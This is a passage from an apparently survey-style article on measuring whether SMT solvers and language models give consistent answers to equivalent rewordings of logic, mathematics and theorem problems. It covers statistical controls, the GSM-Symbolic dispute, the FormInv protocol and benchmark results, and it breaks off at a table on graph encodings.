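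The approximation first sorts the assertions by their patterns, in which numbered placeholders replace the names. In the earlier example, q + r < 9 has the pattern @1 + @2 < 9 and p < q has @1 < @2, regardless of the variable names the scrambler assigns. If two assertions have the same pattern, the program compares the roles their names play in the rest of the formula. It then renames everything in the new order and sorts once more. In the example, both the original and the copy with permuted names become x1 + x2 < 9 and x3 < x1.

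Amrollahi and colleagues made ten versions of each of about 58,000 benchmarks by shuffling the assertions and permuting the names. On a sample of 4,461 benchmarks, their program reduced all ten versions to a single normal form for 87%. Weber's normaliser, which was not designed for permuted names, did so for 12%. The repair therefore stops the original attack in most cases, but a better normaliser can still recognise most benchmarks despite the shuffling and renaming. The competition's scrambler also swaps the arguments of operators, which the new program can't yet undo. If q + r becomes r + q in the example, r takes the name x1 and the normal forms no longer match.

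For the stability test, they gave the solvers cvc5 and Z3 60 seconds per formula. They added up the running times for each set of versions, counting an unsolved formula as 120 seconds, and measured how much the ten totals varied. Normalising reduced the variation in every benchmark category and took less than 0.8% of the total time. In one category, cvc5's typical deviation fell from 286 seconds to 4, while its average total barely changed, from 101,912 to 101,778 seconds.

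In four groups of benchmarks from program verification, the normaliser made the ten versions much more alike but never brought any two to the same form. Z3's running times also varied less in these groups. The deviation fell from 414 to 169 seconds in one group, and only from 559 to 545 in another, while the average total rose by almost a fifth.

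## Measuring inconsistency and ruling out other causes

A language model can give conflicting answers to two versions of a problem by chance, or because the second version is longer or badly translated. Before attributing such conflicts to surface features, a tester has to decide what to count and how many violations to expect even if those features had no effect.

### Five measures on one table

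In this invented example, a model decides whether ten Boolean formulas are satisfiable. It receives each formula in its original form, with the variables renamed, and with the clauses reordered. Each source instance and its two follow-ups form a group.

| Group | Source | Renamed | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | right | right |
| 5 | right | right | wrong |
| 6 | right | wrong | right |
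| 7 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 8–9 | wrong | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in mean accuracy | 70% in every column | 0 |
| Violation rate | 8 of 20 source–follow-up pairs disagree | 40% |
| Groups with every variant correct | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Correct source answers that fail on a follow-up | 3 of 7 | 43% |
| Groups that are consistently wrong | 1 of 10 | 10% |

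Mean accuracy stays at 70% because four pairs go from right to wrong and four go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy depends on the difference between these two numbers, while the violation rate depends on their sum.

The fourth measure has several versions. Zhou and colleagues use a "hidden defect rate", the share of all pairs that have both a correct source answer and a violation. Here that is 4 of 20, or 20%. Dividing by only the pairs with a correct source answer gives 4 of 14, or 29%. Counting whole groups instead of pairs gives the 43% in the table.

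Adding a follow-up to each group can lower the share of groups with every variant correct but never raise it, so two studies are comparable on this measure only if their groups are the same size. If a problem has more than two possible answers, two wrong answers can disagree, which counts as a violation. A group is consistently wrong only if its wrong answers match after applying any answer map.

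### How much disagreement to expect from chance

Suppose a model answers every version of a yes-or-no problem correctly with probability p, independently each time. Two of its answers disagree if exactly one is right, which happens with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

If a model answers each version correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all five right with probability p⁵. If its source answer is right, at least one of the four follow-ups fails with probability 1 − p⁴.

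| p | Pairs that disagree | All five right | At least one of four follow-ups fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 95% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 59% | 34% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 17% | 76% |

Wording has no effect on this model, but at 70% accuracy it would still produce violations in 42% of pairs, slightly more than the 40% in the invented example.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine the noise floor, however. A model that always solves nine problems out of ten and never solves the tenth also scores 90%, but its answers never disagree. If m is the mean accuracy and V is the variance of the success probabilities across problems, the expected disagreement is

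2m(1 − m) − 2V

For a model with 90% accuracy, the floor can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 18%. To measure it, the tester has to run the unchanged prompt several times and count how often the answers disagree.

Repeating both versions is better still. If the model solves the source with probability p and the follow-up with probability q, the disagreement between versions exceeds the average disagreement within each version by (p − q)². With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, answers to the two versions disagree 42% of the time. Repeated answers disagree 18% of the time on the source and 48% on the follow-up, an average of 33%. The excess is 9 percentage points, or 0.3². A tester who repeated only the source would compare 42% with 18% and overstate the effect.

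Counting only cases where the source answer was correct introduces another chance effect, because some of those answers were lucky. Suppose a model always solves half the problems and solves each of the others with probability 0.5. It scores 75% on average, and a third of its correct answers are lucky ones from the harder half. If the tester reruns the correctly answered problems unchanged, the model will fail about 17% of them.

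### Why temperature 0 does not settle the matter

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0 so that random sampling would not cause violations, but the providers of the two reasoning models they tested did not allow it. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, had the same problem with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, whose replies to the same prompt changed from run to run.

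Temperature 0 only hides the model's uncertainty, even when it gives the same reply every time. If a model gives "satisfiable" a probability of 51%, it answers "satisfiable" in every run at temperature 0, so the noise floor appears to be zero. A rewrite that lowers the probability to 49% flips the answer every time, and so does one that lowers it from 99% to 1%. The two violations look identical, but only the second shows that the wording matters much, because an extra space might have been enough to cause the first.

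*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026), a protocol for testing whether models stick to their judgements of theorems after a rewording, uses repeated sampling to separate systematic failures from stochastic ones. Repeating the original prompt at temperature 0 gave almost no variation. Thomas and Thomas then drew eight replies to each item at temperature 0.7. They call a failure systematic if at most two of the eight replies are right, and stochastic if three to five are. Most of the failures were systematic. The classification can be wrong, since a model that is right half the time on a rewording still has a 14% chance of getting at most two of eight right.

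### Equal success on equivalent statements

Olejniczak and colleagues define consistency through success probabilities. They study language models that write whole proofs in Lean, and s(T) is the probability that one attempt at theorem T succeeds. A prover has success invariance if

s(T) = s(T′) for all equivalent statements T and T′

A prover that never proves anything meets this condition. So does one that succeeds half the time on every version of a theorem, even though its attempts at two versions have different outcomes half the time.

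To estimate these probabilities, they wrote 5 to 15 equivalent versions of each of 488 problems and had the provers make 64 attempts at each statement. At a success rate near 50%, 64 attempts give a standard error of about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish 50% from 80% for a single pair of statements, but not from 55%. In one of their clearest examples, a prover failed all 64 attempts at the original and succeeded in all 16 attempts at a rewritten version, a difference too large to be due to chance.

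Researchers often score provers by whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, which has probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ if each attempt succeeds with probability s. This score can hide large differences in s between versions. With 64 attempts, a prover finds a proof 96% of the time if s = 5% and practically always if s = 50%.

### Paired tests and groups

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 source instances and 72 of their follow-ups. If these were separate samples of 100 problems, the gap could easily be due to chance. But each follow-up belongs to a source instance, so the tester can set aside the problems on which both results agree. McNemar's test uses b, the number of problems solved only in the source version, and c, the number solved only in the follow-up version:

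(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the model lost 10 problems and gained 2, the value is 5.3. If it lost 24 and gained 16, the value is 1.6. Accuracy falls by eight points in both cases, but only the first result is significant.

McNemar's test detects changes in accuracy but misses flips that cancel out. In the invented example, renaming the variables makes two correct answers wrong and two wrong answers correct, so the statistic is 0 even though four of the ten pairs are violations. Cochran's Q, which extends the test to more than two versions, has the same limitation. Thomas and Thomas propose using Q on one theorem at a time to test whether the rewording affects the answers. This requires several runs of each version, because with a single run of k versions, Q equals k − 1 whenever the answers differ. To test whether flips exceed the noise, the tester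 can compare, for each group, disagreement between versions with disagreement between repeated runs of the same version.

Error bars also need to account for the groups. Testing 100 source instances in five versions each gives 500 results. If the model solves either all five versions of an instance or none, only 100 of these results are independent, and a standard error that treats all 500 as independent is too small by a factor of about 2.2. One remedy is to draw 100 whole groups at random, with replacement, recalculate the measure, and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the recalculated values gives the error bar.

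Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars, which rest on the central limit theorem, are too small for test sets with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if a model solves all of 20 problems, the usual formula gives error bars of zero width.

### Six possible causes of a violation

| Cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Noise | Run both versions repeatedly and compare disagreement between versions with disagreement within them |
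| Invalid transformation | Solve both instances with a trusted solver, and have people read the follow-ups that most models fail |
| Parsing error | Read the raw replies behind a sample of violations, and count unreadable replies separately |
| Harder or longer follow-up | Make an edit that adds the same length or equally large numbers and changes nothing else |
| Exhausted token budget | Record which replies reached the limit, and rerun them with a higher one |
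| Dependence on surface features | Change one feature at a time, repeatedly, and check whether it predicts success |

Several causes can act together. For example, a longer follow-up may need more reasoning, so the model may run out of tokens before it answers, much as a SAT solver can run out of time on a scrambled formula. In Thomas and Thomas's tests, 15 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies hit the 2,048-token limit. Counting such replies as wrong can create violations, while dropping them may remove the hardest items. Reporting them as a third outcome is safer.

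If a generator gives both versions of a problem fresh random names, neither version is harder on average. This doesn't work when the source instance comes from a published test, because the model may have seen that instance, with its original names, in training.

Correctly predicting a surface feature's effect is stronger evidence that the feature causes inconsistency than ruling out other known causes, since there may be causes nobody thought of. For example, if a model seems to favour the node called A, the tester can give that name to each node in turn and check whether the model's answer follows the name.

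### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

A published dispute shows how hard these causes are to separate, though it is now mostly of historical interest because the models date from 2024 or earlier. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 word problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, and most did worse on the variants. Gemma2-9b's accuracy fell from 87% on the originals to 79.1% on the variants, while GPT-4o's fell only from 95% to 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that GSM8K problems might have leaked into the training data, and hypothesised that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training instead of reasoning logically. They also found it notable that Gemma2-9b's best and worst scores on the 50 sets of variants were more than 12 points apart.

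Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov re-examined these results in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) and argued that such a spread is to be expected. If a model solves each of 100 questions with probability 0.791, independently, its score has a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 4.1

The published figure for Gemma2-9b is 3.0. It is probably smaller because some questions are harder than others, which lowers the variance just as it lowers the noise floor. A standard deviation of 3.0 implies that, given two variants of the same question, the model answered one correctly and the other incorrectly about 18% of the time.

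Ivanova and colleagues then compared each model's accuracy on the originals and the variants using Fisher's exact test. They found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the variants and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. Two of these four results, those for Llama3-8b and Gemma-7b, are doubtful because the published table gives both models exactly the same variant scores as their instruction-tuned versions, down to the standard deviations. Someone may have copied the wrong rows. Joint tests of seven models from different families gave weak evidence of a drop in accuracy (p = 0.047 for the largest model in each family and 0.078 for the smallest).

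They also identified larger numbers as a rival cause. One original problem has a total of 62 toys, but its template draws the total from between 100 and 500. They estimated that the larger numbers in this template lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting three sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%, a loss of 4.5 points. The model's actual drop on the whole benchmark was 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated loss was only 0.8 points. Because the calculation covers a single template, it shows only that larger numbers could explain much of the drop for some models.

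Fisher's test ignores the pairing of originals and variants, and Ivanova and colleagues did not have the results for individual questions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and took the pairing into account. For each model, they fitted an equation for P, the probability of a correct answer:

log(P / (1 − P)) = baseline of the template + effect of being a variant

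They estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates 2,000 times. The effect of being a variant was significant for 8 of the 20 models before any correction for multiple comparisons.

They then added a term for the size of the numbers, measured as the sum of their base-10 logarithms. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. With this term included, the variant effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models. The data can't separate the variant effect in those four from the effect of larger numbers, so it may still be nonzero.

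Changing the prompt helped distinguish the causes further. All the prompts include eight worked examples, which Długosz and colleagues rewrote in four other formats:

- For phi-2, the variant effect persisted in ordinary language but disappeared when the model wrote Python code and a computer did the arithmetic. This suggests that the model had trouble calculating.
- For gemma-2b, it persisted after a simple rewording of the examples but disappeared when they listed the given quantities and the goal under headings. The model may have been losing track of which number belonged to what.
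- For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, it appeared only with the original prompt and did not seem to come from larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues had no explanation for these two other than patterns learned in training.
- Meta-Llama-3-8B left many answers empty when the format changed, so its lower accuracy there partly reflects trouble with the format.

The researchers acknowledge that these explanations are guesses based on behaviour. A model might also do better with a format because that format was more common in its training data.

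In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever names it uses, and someone who doesn't should fail every time. If only the names change, a model should therefore solve the variant with probability 1 if it solved the original and probability 0 if it failed, but Gemma2-9b did not behave this way.

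They are right that a test of mean accuracy can't show whether individual answers flip, as the ten formulas showed. But their standard is stricter than success invariance, which allows occasional errors as long as they are equally likely on every version. They also ran the open models at temperature 0, so their results don't distinguish a strong dependence on names from near ties between answers.

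Some later work routinely reports statistical significance. *GSM-SEM* (2026), a set of GSM8K variants, gives a p-value for each model's drop. In one configuration, Grok 3's drop of 1.09% is not significant (p = 0.165), but Llama 3.1 405B's drop of 4.75% is (p < 0.0001).

### The FormInv protocol

Thomas and Thomas also look at what happens to problems that a model originally got right, but they add several controls. They start from 103 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. GPT-4o rewords each theorem up to eight ways, for instance by turning a comparison around (√x ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √x) or replacing "prime" with its definition. The models under test answer TRUE or FALSE.

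The protocol then looks for invalid rewordings by flagging any that at least six of nine models, or three of four in a smaller panel, fail on after judging the original correctly. For example, one theorem is that a number that divides two others also divides their sum. GPT-4o reworded this as "a number divides the sum of two numbers exactly when it divides each", which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but not 1. People checked 15 rewordings of this type and found 7 wrong, all of which the protocol had flagged. In MathCheck, a published set of reworded mathematics problems, the protocol flagged 4 of 129 groups. Removing those groups moved GPT-4o from second to fourth place among four models.

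The check detects a faulty rewording only if the fault changes the correct answer, and it can also flag a sound rewording when the models share a weakness. In one of the flagged MathCheck groups, "0.5 hours" had become "30 minutes", and all four models multiplied by 30 without converting the units. Thomas and Thomas blame the rewording. But if the text still made clear that the rate was per hour, the models all made the same mistake and removing the group hides a real violation, so someone has to read the flagged items before discarding them.

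Next, the protocol calculates the share of theorems that a model judges correctly in every version and compares it with the share expected by chance. To estimate the chance level, Thomas and Thomas shuffle the model's right and wrong results across all items 10,000 times, which preserves its accuracy but separates results that belong to the same theorem. For the ten formulas, every variant would be correct in about 33% of groups after shuffling, compared with the actual 40%. A share above the chance level means that failures cluster on particular problems, as they did for most of the models.

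The main measure is the conditional inconsistency rate, which is the share of theorems judged correctly in the original wording for which at least one valid rewording leads to a wrong answer. To compare models on identical problems, Thomas and Thomas also calculate this rate on just the theorems that every model judged correctly in the original wording. They write that conditioning on a correct answer removes the effect of accuracy compounding over several versions. However, conditioning only removes the problems that a model got wrong from the start, and chance errors on the rewordings remain. A model that is right 90% of the time regardless of the wording would still fail at least one of six rewordings for 47% of theorems. The eight samples per item are therefore essential to the protocol.

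All the original theorems are true, so a model that always answers TRUE would have an inconsistency rate of zero. Thomas and Thomas therefore wrote a false counterpart to each of 50 theorems, for example by dropping a condition or moving a boundary by one, and had these reworded too.

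## Results on logic and mathematics problems

Researchers have tested language models on equivalent versions of logic puzzles, theorems and competition problems. Some report that accuracy falls by one or two percentage points, while others report that more than a third of the answers change. The experiments differed in their models, edits, problem difficulty and ways of counting.

### Twenty relations for first-order logic

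Zhou and colleagues took their source instances from FOLIO, LogicNLI and ProverQA, three published collections that give each logic problem both in English and as formulas. The 20 relations described earlier produced 76,298 pairs of source and follow-up instances. The researchers sampled up to 200 pairs per relation, 3,091 in total. One relation applied to none of the problems, so the results cover 19. Six models reasoned step by step and then answered True, False or Unknown.

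| Model | Source right | Both right | Answers differ | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.3% | 56.8% | 26.8% | 16.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.5% | 61.0% | 20.8% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 52.4% | 25.4% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 69.9% | 55.7% | 24.7% | 19.6% |
| o4-mini | 69.4% | 56.2% | 22.1% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.4% | 56.7% | 29.4% | 13.9% |

The last three columns add up to 100%. "Answers differ" is the violation rate, and "same wrong answer" is the share of pairs on which the model was wrong without violating the relation.

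GPT-5.2 answered 73.3% of the source problems correctly and got both the source and follow-up versions right in 56.8% of pairs. A model with 73.3% accuracy on each version and independent errors would get both right only 53.8% of the time, so a gap of this size does not by itself show that accuracy fell on the follow-ups. GPT-5.2 lost a correct answer on 16.5% of the pairs and changed a wrong answer on another 10.3%. Some of those changes may have been to another wrong answer, so its accuracy fell by at least 6.2 points. The same calculation gives a drop of at least 4.3 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.6 for Llama 3.3.

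The violation rate depended strongly on the edit. It averaged 33% for renamed symbols, 34% for changes to the conclusion, 25% for rewritten formulas and 16% for changes to the set of premises. These are some of the individual relations, averaged over the six models:

| Edit | Violations |
|---|---|
| Add "or five times five equals one" to the conclusion | 37.5% |
| Rename a predicate | 34.0% |
| Negate the conclusion twice | 33.4% |
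| Rename a constant | 32.1% |
| Turn "if A then B" into "not A, or B" | 26.5% |
| Repeat a premise | 15.9% |
| Reorder the premises | 14.8% |
| Add an irrelevant premise | 14.8% |

The edit at the top is also the least convincing, because a model that uses only the premises could justify answering Unknown. DeepSeek Reasoner changed its answer on 53% of the pairs with this edit.

Adding worked examples to the prompt helped some models, but the violation rate did not reliably indicate which ones. o4-mini's accuracy on the source problems rose from 69.4% to 81.1% and its consistent errors fell from 21.7% to 10.6%, but its violation rate barely changed, from 22.1% to 21.8%. GPT-5.2's violation rate fell from 26.8% to 18.6%, while its consistent errors rose slightly.

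### How much of this is wording?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models approximate logical reasoning by matching patterns. They did not rerun the unchanged problems, so they did not measure how often answers change by chance. The mildest edits, reordering or repeating premises, changed about 15% of the answers, which can serve as a rough baseline. Renaming a predicate changed about 34%, or about 19 points more than that baseline.

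*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, did include reruns. It tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B on chains of if-then rules, with each rule rewritten in one of three ways: "if A then B" became "not A, or B", a statement gained a double negation, or a negated "and" became an "or" of negations. The mixed version used a randomly chosen rewrite at each reasoning step. Between 21.1% and 37.5% of the answers differed from those to the original problems, about 20 percentage points more than when the same model answered the originals twice.

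Accuracy fell by up to 20 points on the rewritten problems, but this may be because the rewritten rules are harder to read. Liu and colleagues therefore compared two rewritten versions with each other. Qwen3-Next-80B gave different answers to the mixed version and the "not A, or B" version on 19.2% of the problems, compared with 2.6% when the problem was unchanged. Between the same two versions, o3's answers went from right to wrong on 12.5% of the problems and from wrong to right on 10.8%, so neither version was much harder on average, though each could still be harder on particular problems. Explaining the rewriting rules in the prompt made little difference. Gemini's accuracy on the mixed version rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

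This is good evidence that wording affects answers by more than chance. It does not show that every violation in the larger study is real, and Zhou and colleagues' example of the effect of renaming is probably a false report.

The source problem concerns a model that summarises text. The premises state that this summarisation model is trained with machine learning algorithms, and that such algorithms are supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning. Other premises rule out the last two. The tested model correctly answered True to the conclusion that the summarisation model is trained with supervised learning. In the follow-up, abstract labels replaced the predicates, and the tested model answered Unknown. The paper attributes this change to reliance on familiar words.

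But Unknown is the correct answer to the follow-up. Its five premises all have the form "for all x, if ...", so they would hold even if nothing had trained the summarisation model. The conclusion is that at least one x with certain properties trained it, which premises of this form can't establish. According to the English source, the model had been trained with algorithms, but the formula means only that anything used to train it is a machine learning algorithm. This error was in the formula before anyone renamed a predicate, and the renaming exposed it because the researchers generated the new English text from the formula.

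The audit described earlier, which found five false reports among 360 violations, was not designed to catch disagreements between a source problem's text and its formula. We can't tell from one example how common such mismatches are, but they could help explain why some edits caused more violations than others. Renaming a predicate led to new English for every premise in this example, and editing a conclusion replaces the original conclusion, while reordering can leave every sentence unchanged. A tester could separate the effect of mismatches from that of the edits themselves by translating the unchanged formulas into English and using the result as another follow-up.

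A model's outside knowledge can also make its answers inconsistent. One source problem states that Tom lives in Lawton Park, a neighbourhood in Seattle, and asks whether Tom is a citizen of Washington. The reference answer is Unknown because no premise places Seattle in Washington. A model that answers True has broken the rule to use only the premises, and it may well answer Unknown when the places have invented names. That change in answer is a real violation, but it comes from the model's knowledge of geography, and its logic may be fine.

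### New names and new settings in competition problems

Unlike renaming a variable, changing a number in a problem usually changes the work needed to solve it. The smallest value of x² − 6x + 11 is 2, and it is still 2 if x is renamed q. If the 6 is changed to 8, the smallest value is −5. A tester cannot work out −5 from the old answer alone, so there is no answer map between the two versions. The new calculation may also be harder.

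In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) made both kinds of change to the same problems. They collected 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, and produced five new versions of each. Four of the versions only rename the variables and parameters. In a problem about the volume of a buoy, for example, V becomes "volume" (descriptive), "calendar" (unrelated), "surfacearea" (misleading) or "mnbvcxza" (random letters).

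The fifth version changes the setting but is meant to keep the solution plan. The original buoy is a cylinder with a cone at each end. The new one has only one cone and a different rule for which surfaces count. The solver must still write down the volume and surface area, eliminate a variable and find the maximum. The best ratio of height to radius changes from about 0.89 to about 1.55, and finding it now requires solving a cubic equation.

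The researchers tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025, including the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, Gemini 2.5, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and Llama 4. These are the scores of five of them, in per cent:

| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Random | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
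| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

o3 lost 4.7 points with random letters and 12.9 in the new setting. The 4.7 is its worst result with new names. With descriptive names it did slightly better than on the originals, and its average loss over the four renamings was 2.3 points. Losses in points also flatter weak models, which have few to lose. GPT-4o's loss of 1.8 points with random letters was more than a quarter of its score, whereas o3's 4.7 was less than a tenth.

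Hao and colleagues interpret the larger loss in the new settings as a failure to carry a plan over from one setting to another, but difficulty explains much of it. They had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compare the original and new problems without seeing any results. It judged 537 pairs equally difficult and 487 harder in the new setting. On the equally difficult pairs, the average loss was 3.4 points, compared with about 10 on all the problems. The models solved fewer of the original problems in these pairs (21.5% against 28% overall), but even as a share of the original score, the loss was less than half as large. The largest average loss from renaming on the same pairs was 2.0 points.

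The new problems may also contain mistakes. o3 wrote them, and five runs of o3 checked them. The researchers calculate that a flawed problem had less than one chance in ten billion of passing, but this assumes the five runs are independent, and runs of the same model can easily make the same mistake. People also inspected a tenth of the accepted versions and found no substantive errors, which is better evidence that the problems are sound.

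A follow-up experiment suggests that failures on renamed problems differ from failures on problems moved to new settings. Four models retried altered problems that they had failed despite solving the originals, both with and without the opening lines of an expert's solution. On renamed problems, the opening lines turned failure into success in 90 cases and success into failure in 28. They made no significant difference on problems in new settings. Models also retried the renamed problems with the beginning of their own solution to the original, with the names changed to match, but this didn't help significantly.

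### Reworded theorems, easy and hard

Thomas and Thomas applied the protocol described earlier to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. On the first 50 theorems, accuracy ranged from 86% to 96%.

All nine models judged 43 of these theorems correctly in the original wording. At least one valid rewording then led DeepSeek V3 to a wrong answer on 4.7% of the 43, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 41.9%. On the full set of 103 theorems, the figures were 9.5% and 41.7%. Noise does not explain the gap between the two models, because it remained with eight samples per item. Haiku failed systematically on at least one rewording of 35.4% of the theorems it had judged correctly in the original wording, and DeepSeek V3 on 4.0%. Most of the other models were between 8% and 18%, too close together to rank with so few theorems.

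Rewording was more likely to make a model reject a true theorem than accept a false one. Among theorems it had originally judged correctly, Haiku changed its answer on 39.6% of the true ones and 14.6% of the false ones. For Sonnet, the figures were 12.8% and 6.7%.

Some striking differences between models rest on very few items. On the 50 theorems, Claude Sonnet got 16.7% of the reversed comparisons wrong and GPT-4o got none wrong, but Sonnet's rate was only 8.3% on the larger set. For one of the failures, it is also debatable which answer was wrong. Sonnet agreed that √x ≥ 0 for every real number x but denied that 0 ≤ √x, which is a contradiction. The denial was marked wrong because Lean, by convention, sets the square root of a negative number to 0. In ordinary mathematics, √x is not a real number when x is negative, so the denial may be the better answer.

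Thomas and Thomas then used 100 harder theorems, on which accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%. On the easier set, rewordings of "if" and "exactly when" had an average failure rate of 22%, and about half of those failures were due to faulty rewordings. The other seven types had rates between 4% and 9%. On the harder theorems, all eight types had rates between 28% and 35%. These rates include wrong answers on theorems that the model already got wrong in the original wording, so they don't show that wording mattered more on the harder theorems.

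A separate measure of how much the results varied between versions of a theorem roughly doubled. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, varied least on the hard theorems but had no clear advantage on the easy ones. The researchers suggest that deliberation helps when a theorem is hard enough to need it. This is difficult to judge because the token limits differed. The reasoning models could use 4,096 tokens and most of the others only 20, so the comparison is partly between models that could work through the theorem and models that had to answer at once.

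### Broader collections

*InvariantBench*, which Wasi, Khan and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 16 tasks with 1,200 problems in four equivalent forms each. Across 15 models, changing the form lowered accuracy by 1–5% for strong models and by more than 10 points for smaller ones. But the rate of full consistency was under 5% for most models and just over 48% for the best, compared with more than 98% for people.

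If full consistency means getting all four forms right, low accuracy could explain much of the inconsistency. A model with 83% accuracy on each form and independent errors would be fully consistent on about 48% of problems. Any model that averages above 76% must get all four forms right on at least 5% of problems, however its errors are distributed. Most of the 15 models would therefore have to average 76% or less. The consistency rates reflect both ordinary mistakes and sensitivity to form, and only sensitivity to form is a failure of invariance.

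In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) report that larger models can be less stable than smaller ones. They gave 19 science and mathematics problems to seven open models from the Hermes 4, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss families. Each problem came in eight versions, such as a paraphrase, a reordering of the facts or a business setting. Although the title refers to agents, each test was a single prompt and reply.

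The researchers turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close it was to a reference solution treated the same way. They counted a reply as stable if this score changed by less than 0.05 between versions of a problem. Qwen3-30B was the most stable, at 79.6%, and gpt-oss-20b the least, at 27.0%. The researchers did not check whether the final answers were right. A reply with one wrong digit can score almost the same as a correct one, and a correct solution in different words can score much lower. The models also ran only once per version, with random sampling and a limit of 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some reasoning short.

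De Zarzà and colleagues' claim about size does not hold across all their results. The smaller Qwen3 model was more stable than the larger one, but in the gpt-oss family the larger model was much more stable (64.5% against 27.0%). Which of the two Hermes models ranked higher depended on the measure. Every model did worse when the problem included a contrasting scenario, but the researchers acknowledge that this edit does not strictly preserve the problem's meaning.

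### Why the sizes differ

The results can rank differently depending on the measure used. For example, a loss of a few points of accuracy on renamed Putnam problems looks smaller than a 27% violation rate on logic problems, but the two figures measure different things. Three of the experiments can also be compared on a common measure, the share of correctly answered source problems that were answered incorrectly after an edit.

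| Experiment | Edit | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | One of 19 logical edits | 17–23%, depending on the model |
| Hao and colleagues | New names | 30–36%, depending on the type of name |
| Hao and colleagues | New setting | 57% |
| Thomas and Thomas | At least one of about six rewordings | 5–42%, depending on the model |

On this measure, renaming hurt performance on the Putnam problems more than the logical edits hurt performance on the logic problems. Accuracy fell only slightly after renaming because the models also solved many renamed problems whose originals they had failed.

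Difficulty probably accounts for much of that turnover. Some correct answers are lucky and would turn wrong on an unchanged rerun, and problems this hard probably produce many of them. Each model also attempted each version only once. When Hao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash three times, individual answers varied between runs even though the overall scores were similar. The 30–36% therefore includes an unknown amount of noise. The gap between Haiku and DeepSeek V3 on the theorems is better evidence of sensitivity to wording, because the theorems were easier and the models were more certain of their answers, although each theorem gave the models several chances to fail.

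The edits also differ in how much they change. Renaming a variable in a Putnam problem leaves every other word in place, whereas the renamed logic problems could be reworded in entirely new and rather stilted sentences. New settings change the mathematics itself, so their 57% isn't comparable to the other figures.

Most of the models behind these rates are now out of date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer generations since GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, and o3, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 are even older. The newest model in these experiments is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Hao and colleagues tested on a sample of 100 Putnam problems. Random-letter names lowered its score from 58.8% to 47.1% on the 85 problems with usable results for both versions, a larger drop than for any of the 18 earlier models. The margin of error is about nine points either way, and the result would not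 be significant after correcting for the four kinds of renaming tested. Hao and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark by Golikov and others, who changed the text of problems from the AIME, an American school competition, in 13 ways and found that leading models largely withstood the changes.

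## Results on graphs and board positions

Graphs allow a cleaner test of whether a model's answers depend on names than logic problems written in English, where changing the names can require rewording sentences. A graph's node numbers carry no meaning, and a program can swap them without changing any other word. But a language model receives the graph as text, and there are many ways to write the same graph.

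### Three choices in writing a graph

Herbst and colleagues divide the writing into three choices. One is the node labels. Another is the data structure that records the edges, together with the order of its entries. The last is the syntax, such as plain text, the data format JSON, or code for NetworkX or PyG, two Python libraries for graphs. Here is the four-node graph from earlier sections, without its edge lengths, in three data structures:

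| Data structure | Text |
|---|---|
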